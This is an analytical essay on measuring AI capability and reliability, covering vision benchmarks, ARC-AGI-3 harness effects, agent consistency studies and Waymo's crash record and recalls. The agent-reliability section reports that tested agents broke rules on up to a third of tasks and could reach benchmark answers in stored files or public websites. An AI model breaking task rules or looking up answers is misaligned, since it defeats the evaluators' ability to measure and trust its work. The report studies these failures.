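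The results are more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 10.7% on counting and 38.3% on recognising things such as colours and actions. Astra scored 27.5% and 66.7%. Recognition improved much more in percentage points, but the odds of a correct answer rose about 3.2-fold on both. Counting looks like a persistent weakness mainly because its starting score was so much lower, though it could still be one if the remaining questions are of a harder kind.

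Multiple-choice scores also need to be corrected for lucky guesses. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), models chose from five answers to a counting question and got between 19.5% and 20.7% right. Guessing would give 20%, so these scores are no evidence that the models could do the task. People got 86.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 did reach 52.6% on a sub-task that involved only the visible objects, so it could do part of the task.

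Machines already do better than people on some other spatial questions. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that Astra beat people on real photographs in every category. It scored 94.2% on questions such as which object is closer, where people scored 87.2%, and 85.6% on whether something lay within a certain number of centimetres, where people scored 71.3%. In simulated scenes, however, people beat all the standard models. The people and the models also answered different subsets of the questions. Two participants said that judging centimetres from a picture felt unnatural, and people don't need to do this to walk around a kitchen without bumping into anything.

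Models also fail such tests for reasons other than poor perception. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) had a model write down what was in a diagram before solving a counting problem about it. In 115 of its 144 errors, the description was exactly right and the model went wrong afterwards. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 usually recognised the individual shapes in scenes where it miscounted them.

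This affects how long the weakness will last. If models see the parts but lose track of them, tools and better ways of keeping track may be enough, and the gains from writing code suggest this. Zhang and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental. They found that vision programs models write themselves often fail on realistic pictures, and that a model has to look at the picture again to notice the failure. The evidence so far supports them on their hardest tasks, but it comes from models older than Astra.

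### The software around the model

The ARC-AGI tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs, show how much a score can depend on the set-up. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Scores on version 2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026, though the 95.0% is OpenAI's own figure. The odds of a correct answer grew about 600-fold in those sixteen months, compared with 17-fold in seven years on ImageNet.

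ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. The score depends on whether the player finishes the game and on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same unpublished games.

The difference lies in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning setting at "none".

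OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was working out the game again on every move because the official harness discarded its earlier reasoning and eventually its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation.

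Much of the publicity compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison mixes a better model with better software. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is a 20-fold gain in odds, while the mixed comparison suggests a 12,000-fold gain. Odds are only a rough guide here because the score also counts moves.

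The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter score is better for judging what customers can do with Astra, since OpenAI's products have those memory features.

The human baseline also needs careful reading. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, while OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. Both can be true because a game counts as solvable if some people finish it, while the average includes everyone who got stuck or took a roundabout route.

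OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scores so high that later models have almost no room to improve, which researchers call saturation. Its efficiency is also impressive, because in that harness it used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few moves, even after machines could finish the games. A very low first score on a test evidently gives little idea of how long models will take to saturate it.

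Beating the test is much weaker evidence that models can see well. According to OpenAI, the harness sends each screen to the model as text, so a model can play without processing any images. The games are also closed domains in Narayanan's sense, so developers can make as many practice games of that type as they want. ARC Prize describes their rules as deterministic and says they lack the complexity of the real world. The result challenges sceptics who said that models could not learn unfamiliar rules, but not those who doubt that models can cope with ordinary scenes.

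### From a score to a job: radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three people behind the 2012 ImageNet winner, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The inference seemed natural because radiologists examine images, and programs had just passed the human score on ImageNet.

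Nine years later, general models were still well behind on difficult scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared five of them with radiologists and trainees on 50 hard cases, each of which called for a diagnosis from the images. GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Type of scan | Cases | Radiologists | Trainees | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 24 | 79% | 57% | 22% |
| MRI | 13 | 98% | 58% | 45% |
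| X-ray | 13 | 89% | 53% | 31% |

This is weak evidence about today's systems. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the jump in BabyVision scores shows how much can change in that time. The researchers also picked hard cases, so the model may have done far better on everyday scans. And these were general models, whereas hospitals mostly buy programs built to look for one or two conditions. Such a program can be very good at detecting those conditions and still be no help when the scan shows something else.

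The effect on employment is easier to see. In 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. One employer can't represent a whole profession, but this growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that the job was disappearing. Hinton told the Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

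Software that scores better at reading scans need not reduce the number of radiologists, even if it saves them time. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Suppose that reading scans takes up half of their working day and that software halves the time it needs. Each patient then takes 25% less of a radiologist's time. If faster and cheaper scans lead doctors to order a third more of them, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. Benchmarks can test whether programs match radiologists at reading scans, but not whether hospitals will let the programs work without a radiologist checking the results, and Hinton's forecast depended on both.

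## Measuring reliability when failures are rare

A hospital that let a program read scans without a radiologist checking them would need to know more than the program's average score. Suppose two programs each average 80% on 100 tasks. Program A always succeeds on the same 80 and always fails on the other 20, so its owner can find those 20 and give them to people. Program B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. It will succeed five times out of five on a task only 33% of the time, and its user can't tell beforehand which attempts will fail. HumanSightBench, which gave credit if any of three attempts was right, would score program A at 80% and program B at 99%.

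An average also doesn't show how much damage the failures do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two file-management programs that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), it is common in systems that act on their own for most failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic. If the catastrophic ones happen once in a million attempts, a test of a few hundred tasks will almost certainly contain none.

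### What a clean record shows

If a car has the same chance F of failing in every mile, its chance of getting through one mile is 1 − F. Its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF) when F is small. This chance drops to 5% when nF equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A car with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore drive n miles without a failure less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A car that has gone 300 miles without a failure could still plausibly fail once every 100 miles.

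In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They started from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

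Safe cars could easily fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still average about 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of none. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

Showing that cars are better than people takes much longer, as Kalra and Paddock's figures show:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
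|---|---|---|---|
| **Human rate per 100 million miles** | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| **Miles to show a rate no higher than this, with no failures** | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| **Miles to show a 20% lower rate** | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows for failures and gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The distances are so long because counts of rare events vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number. In 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths, and self-driving cars that were 20% safer would cause about 99. Chance alone could easily change the self-driving cars' count by 10, so the gap of 25 is only just large enough. Kalra and Paddock estimate that proving a 5% lower death rate would take 215 billion miles.

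The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars protected people better in crashes. A driverless car with a death rate 20% below the human rate of 1994 would have been more dangerous than human drivers in 2013.

Larger fleets can drive the required miles sooner. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list thread for safety engineers, one contributor asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. RAND's fleet would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, the distance needed to estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. The contributor calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. But a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already deployed them, exposing the public to the risk the test was supposed to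 measure.

### Why smooth rides prove little

In early October 2026 a writer for Understanding Robots described five robotaxi rides in San Francisco, three with Waymo and one each with Zoox and Tesla. All five went almost perfectly. The only mistake was a small one. When a road sign blocked its lane, the Zoox car reversed about 100 feet to make room to change lanes, where an experienced driver would probably have moved over earlier. The writer argued that even 10 or 100 typical rides should now pass without a mistake, so a rider would learn little from them about which system is best.

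A hundred rides without a crash are weak evidence that a car is safe. At five miles each, they total 500 miles, so the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the crash rate at about one every 170 miles. A car that crashed once every 10,000 miles, over 50 times the human rate of reported crashes, would complete all hundred rides without a crash 95% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a car as safe as a human driver. A passenger who has seen only those rides can hardly tell the two cars apart. A bad ride is more informative, because a car that runs a red light on its third trip is unlikely to be one that does so only once in a million trips.

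The circumstances of these rides weaken the evidence further. Zoox passengers had to start at the company's storefront and choose from about a dozen destinations, which Zoox may have picked because they were easy to reach. Tesla let passengers travel over a large part of the Bay Area, but with a safety driver behind the wheel. Only a large driverless service produces enough relevant miles. Waymo reports more than 270 million through July 2026, which is enough to compare injuries but far too few to prove a 20% reduction in deaths.

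### What the constant rate leaves out

The 3/n rule assumes that every mile tests the same system under the same conditions, but companies change the software. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles without a death between two updates. If only the miles on the current version count, the upper bound is 15 deaths per 100 million miles, 14 times the human rate. Counting every mile since the company began gives a much smaller upper bound, but it assumes that no update has made the cars more dangerous. The right bound lies between the two and depends on how much each update changed.

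Expanding to new cities causes a similar problem. If a fleet has had no failures and 1% of its miles were in snow, the upper bound on its failure rate in snow is 100 times as high as the bound for all its driving. A company that expands from Phoenix to Minneapolis will therefore have driven few of its failure-free miles in the winter weather it now faces.

Cars in one fleet also run the same software, so they can fail together. A faulty update or a network outage can affect a thousand cars in the same minute, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. A fleet could therefore drive hundreds of millions of miles without a death and then have several in an afternoon from one cause.

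A researcher in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread, who had revisited the RAND calculation with colleagues, said that such calculations assume "invariance of everything". He still found them useful, because a company that can't support its safety claim even under these ideal conditions is claiming too much. In his own approach, he estimates how much the driving adds to evidence gathered before the cars went on the road, such as the precautions taken in their design. This is more realistic than treating a new car as a complete unknown and can reduce the distance needed, but the result then depends on how far an outsider trusts the company's earlier evidence. Kalra and Paddock also recommended simulations and staged trials, but warned that even these might not establish safety in advance.

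### How errors compound

Most autonomous work consists of many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Engineers call a tenfold cut in the failure rate a nine of reliability, because it adds a 9 to the success rate. Each nine lets a system handle a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. So an improvement from 99% to 99.9%, which looks trivial on a chart of accuracy, can turn a system that usually fails at a long task into one that usually completes it. The length of task a system can complete also depends heavily on the success rate required. If errors arrive at a constant rate, the 80% time horizon (the longest task that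 a system completes 80% of the time) is only about a third of the 50% horizon.

The formula often underestimates success, because a failed step need not ruin the task. If a robot notices and corrects nine out of ten of its errors, its success rate rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, and from 37% to 90% over 100 steps. Levine saw this chance to correct mistakes as an advantage of folding T-shirts over driving. The formula also underestimates success if errors are concentrated in certain tasks. If half the tasks have a 98% chance of success per step and the other half never fail, the average per step is still 99%, but 57% of the 100-step tasks succeed.

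### Are more accurate agents more reliable?

AI agents are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Narayanan, tested agents based on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The first of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and handling files. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and the group used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors.

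The group ran every task five times under identical conditions. They also gave the agents five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. To measure consistency, they scored each task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

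Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the results. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability score (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency of outcomes over five runs | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 83% | 90% |
| Ability to tell its successes from its failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
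| Tasks completed without breaking a rule | 67% | 99% |

The consistency scores imply that, on roughly 21% to 31% of tasks, the least accurate agent succeeded in some of the five runs and failed in others. For the most accurate agent, the range was about 16% to 23%. It succeeded almost five times as often but was only a little more consistent across runs. Its stated confidence was also barely better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones, so a user could not rely on it to decide which answers to check.

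Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. They found moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents usually handled broken tools well, but some did worse when a request was reworded.

However, the overall score is a poor measure of how far reliability lags behind. It counts an agent that always fails as perfectly consistent, which raises weak models' scores. Even the least accurate agent had a perfect score for coping with broken tools, which left no room for improvement there. The part of the score that rates an agent's confidence also rises with accuracy. By the group's formula, an agent that always claimed 90% confidence would score 0.32 if it were right 16.7% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time,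 without knowing any more about its own mistakes. The separate measures are more informative, and they show different trends. Consistency improved slowly, but the share of tasks in which an agent broke a rule fell from 33% to 1%, a larger proportional drop than in errors. Another language model judged the rule-breaking and may have missed some.

The group has corrected a mistake in its preprint's formula, which gave a consistency score of zero to every task without a unanimous result. The 30% to 75% range it first published is therefore wrong. The group also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a stored file or on public websites, and closed these loopholes. The final results still cover only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and don't include GPT-6 Astra. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, 2026) tested 10 models on long tasks and also concluded that researchers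 should measure reliability alongside capability.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *New Paper* that perfect accuracy would make agents reliable, since an agent that is always right is also consistent, but they think agents are far from it. They estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. The most accurate agent in their tests had not reached 90%. A programmer who reviews an agent's code before using it can manage with much lower accuracy.

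### What each nine costs

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that progress in such fields is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and in his view "every single nine is the same amount of work". He estimated that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in those five years. He is wary of demonstrations because a perfect Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 made him think the product was very close.

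Karpathy gave the figure of two or three nines in five years from memory and said he wasn't sure of it. He also didn't say what unit of work it applied to. Like him, Rabanser and colleagues expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, though this is their judgement and not a result of their tests. They give it as a reason not to extend their own trend in a straight line, which would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years.

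The best argument for the claim comes from the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Once developers have fixed the common failures, those that remain are rarer and more varied, so each extra nine of reliability requires a search through about ten times as many miles or attempts as the last. By itself, this suggests that each nine should take more work. The work might stay level if the fleet also grows tenfold, or if better software finds the interesting cases with less effort. It could even fall if a model learns something general that fixes many rare failures at once.

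Patel pressed Karpathy on this last possibility. Like Levine, he argued that pretrained models now supply much of the perception and common sense that driverless-car engineers had to build, so applying such a model to a new field might be more like moving a driverless car to another city. Karpathy doubted that the models supplied so much, because they still had many gaps, but he agreed that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical. The number of nines needed also varies by job. Karpathy thought that much casual programming could tolerate errors, while a mistake in production software might leak millions of people's personal data.

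To test Karpathy's claim, a developer would have to track one system under fixed operating conditions and record both its failure rate and the total work spent on it, in engineer-hours, computing and test miles. If he is right, each nine, meaning each tenfold fall in the failure rate, will take the same amount of work. Two or three successive nines that each took half as much work as the one before, or twice as much, would refute the claim. The dates when a system reached each nine aren't enough to test it, because a company that doubles its staff may gain a nine in half the time with the same total work. The claim is less pessimistic than it sounds, because if work continues at a steady pace and each nine takes the same amount, the length of task a system can handle will grow exponentially.

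ImageNet gives a rough idea of how uneven the pace can be. The winners gained about 0.12 of a nine a year up to 2012, 0.22 a year over the next three years, when deep networks took over, and 0.10 a year after that. Nobody recorded the total work behind these gains, and wrong labels distort the later scores, but the jump after 2012 suggests that each nine may take a steady amount of work only until someone finds a better method.

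## Self-driving cars judged by their record

Waymo's robotaxis are the best-documented case of autonomy outside a laboratory. According to Waymo's published safety data, they had covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) put the total three months earlier at a little over 220 million, so the fleet was driving roughly 4 million miles a week.

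Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides in November 2026, while Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* gives 13. The cars drove some of their miles empty, on the way to charging depots or between passengers. Waymo's safety data don't show what share of miles was empty, but 4 million miles divided by 500,000 rides is about eight miles of driving per ride. Assuming the average passenger travelled five miles, over a third of the miles would have been empty.

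### The crash figures

The table compares Waymo's crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 1,020 | 182 | 82% fewer |
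| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's counts include crashes that other drivers caused. In collisions with other vehicles, its cars did best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. They did least well in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. Front-to-rear collisions made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The company doesn't publish who was at fault, so the figures don't show how often its cars hit the vehicle in front rather than being hit from behind.

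The gaps in injury crashes and serious crashes are both far too large to be luck, although the exact percentage is less certain for serious crashes. A fleet that had three serious crashes could plausibly have a true average of about one to nine over that distance, which puts the reduction somewhere between 85% and 99%.

### How Waymo builds the human comparison

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated cars, even those that cause only minor damage. Waymo uses these reports to count its own crashes. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and state mileage estimates, covering only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the same counties. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city.

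NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate it uses for human drivers. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury rates have no such correction.

The human rate is also based on the number of vehicles in crashes, whereas many official statistics count the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. Waymo counts only its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the rate per driver. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so using crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

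The result depends heavily on the human benchmark for San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The San Francisco area supplied 30% of Waymo's miles but over half of the expected injury crashes. Without San Francisco, Waymo still has 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the other four areas.

### Who has checked it

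Waymo published its method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. Its current figures are calculated the same way over nearly five times that distance. Waymo also lets anyone download the mileage and the list of crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a different check, using insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than cars with human drivers. Against human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains very little of the difference. Using federal data, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) separately reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but that its crash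 rate per million miles is falling. Both checks are useful, but Waymo helped with the first and files the crash reports used in the second.

Some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete, as the journalist Andrew Hawkins reported when the total stood at 170 million miles. There are several possible gaps:

- **Bad drivers in the average.** The human rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for judging what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but a careful driver does better than average. Suppose that impaired drivers caused half of all injury crashes while driving very few of the miles. Everyone else's rate would then be about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 64% lower.
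- **Empty cars.** A car without passengers has fewer people to injure. But an airbag can open in an empty Waymo, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.
- **Missing police reports.** Waymo classes a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and some reports arrive late. If ten more serious crashes came to light, the reduction would fall from 95% to 78%.
- **Crashes without contact.** The comparison leaves out a crash if nothing touched the Waymo. Police data treat human drivers the same way, but a robotaxi that stops in a strange place and makes two other cars collide would not count against it.
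- **Hours of the day.** Human drivers crash more at night, and the mileage data don't show when people drive. This could make Waymo look better or worse, depending on when its cars are busy.

None of these seems large enough to eliminate an 82% reduction. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, and anyone disputing it would have to show which number is wrong and by how much.

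### Deaths

There is much less evidence on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths in 271.3 million miles, depending on which year's rate is used. Waymo doesn't give deaths separately, but it counts three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three crashes in the comparison were fatal. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer deaths more than half the time, so the count can't yet show whether Waymo's fleet is safer than human drivers. The national rate may also be the wrong standard, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison.

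Some indirect evidence about deaths comes from a simulation by Waymo's researchers, who reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran this test itself, and because the test used only crashes that people had caused, it couldn't reveal kinds of fatal crash that only a robotaxi would cause. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths from a fleet with far fewer serious injuries, but this remains an inference.

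### Closed lanes

Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. The company first offered the public driverless rides on freeways in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

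Waymo's own account of what followed is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form a manufacturer files when it recalls a vehicle. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes to its operations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. By 29 June, every car able to drive itself had the new software.

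Public freeway rides began to return on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's next filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In one, on 5 November, three robotaxis entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The last three incidents came three days after Waymo had tried to reduce this risk by adjusting where its cars could drive, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*.

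On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment, even after corrections made in the spring. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must give evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations before the DMV will lift the ban. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The company says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

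Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. The recall for closed lanes had no final fix by the end of the month, so the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes thirteen times before the June update and did so eleven times in the autumn, so Waymo had not removed the problem when it returned to the freeways. We can't tell whether the rate fell without knowing the number of freeway miles in each period.

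### Police signals, school buses and floods

The other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May a robotaxi stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car drove forward and hit another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A crash report reposted as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same event. It records a collision in Austin at 8 miles per hour with no reported injuries. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

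The car's perception was good enough to recognise the officer's signal, but the car mistakenly treated the instruction as over when it could no longer see the officer. A human driver would usually remember that the officer was still standing behind the truck.

Waymo's cars had similar difficulty with school buses. Drivers in the United States must normally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo issued a software update in late 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under review came after the update.

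Waymo also recalled cars over flooded roads in spring 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* traces the recall to 20 April, when an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. In May, the company paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

A CNN analysis in June found hundreds of alleged robotaxi incidents, including running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic and entering crime scenes. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that most rides are uneventful. Over many millions of miles, the incident rate could be low or high depending on how many incidents went unrecorded, so the list is more useful for finding types of failure than for measuring how common they are.

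### How a low average can hide a serious gap

The closed-lane incidents are consistent with the low crash rate. A fleet's overall crash rate is an average of its rates in different situations, weighted by the share of miles driven in each. If a situation is rare enough, the cars can handle it very badly without noticeably changing the average.

Suppose that one mile in 100,000 goes through an awkward type of road closure, and that Waymo's cars have injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate. In 271.3 million miles, they would have driven only about 2,700 miles through such closures and had roughly one injury crash there. That would add about 0.004 to their overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is too little for a statistician to notice in the total.

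The real incidents did not add to the crash rate, because nobody was hit. At last spring's pace, Waymo's fleet would have driven about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, with about 15 expected injury crashes. The closed-lane incidents came to about one per 2 million miles of all driving, but they were concentrated on a small part of the road network, with workers on foot nearby. People drive into construction zones too, but the recall reports don't give a rate for human drivers.

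The gap is also systematic, because every car has the same software. Seven cars that enter one closure on one day are in effect a single driver making the same mistake seven times. A fleet ten times as large would encounter ten times as many closures and repeat the mistake in each one that the software handles wrongly.

Higher speed makes such mistakes more dangerous. At 25 miles per hour, a car can usually handle a confusing scene by braking. At 60, it covers 88 feet every second, so it travels a sixth of a mile if it keeps moving while it waits ten seconds for a remote worker's answer. A good record on city streets is therefore weak evidence of safety on freeways.

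Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, suspects the cause is how Waymo now builds its software. According to Clubic, which cites an interview he gave to The Verge, he thinks the cars have mishandled subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since Waymo switched from rules written by engineers to a system that learns to drive from examples. Such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. Marcus gives a similar explanation for why the car drove toward a man carrying a stop sign. This is one expert's view. In its filing, Waymo blames the cars' priorities as well as their recognition, and both explanations could be true.

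An optimist can fairly answer that Waymo found the problem before anyone was hurt, and that one successful update would correct every car at once, which no one can do for millions of human drivers. But this advantage depends on the updates working, and with both construction zones and school buses, the same kind of mistake happened again after an update.

### Help from people

The crash figures don't measure how often people help the cars. Waymo says its remote assistance lets a car ask a person for information in difficult or uncommon situations. When Senator Ed Markey asked robotaxi companies about their remote staff, Waymo similarly said that its workers only advise the car, which does the driving itself. Under SAE International's definitions, a car that receives such advice is still at Level 4. Waymo says an outside audit found the programme in line with the industry's best practices.

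Its safety data still don't include the rate of requests. At 4 million miles a week, one request per 100 miles would mean 40,000 a week, or an average of about four a minute. One request per 10,000 miles would mean 400 a week. Both rates are compatible with the crash table, although a company handling 100 times as many requests would be running a very different business.

An average rate would not be enough either, because many cars may need help at the same moment. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, like the road closures, affected many cars at once. Traffic signals went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm, and that the rush of requests had caused delays. If staff could handle four requests a minute, 500 arriving together would take them about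 two hours.

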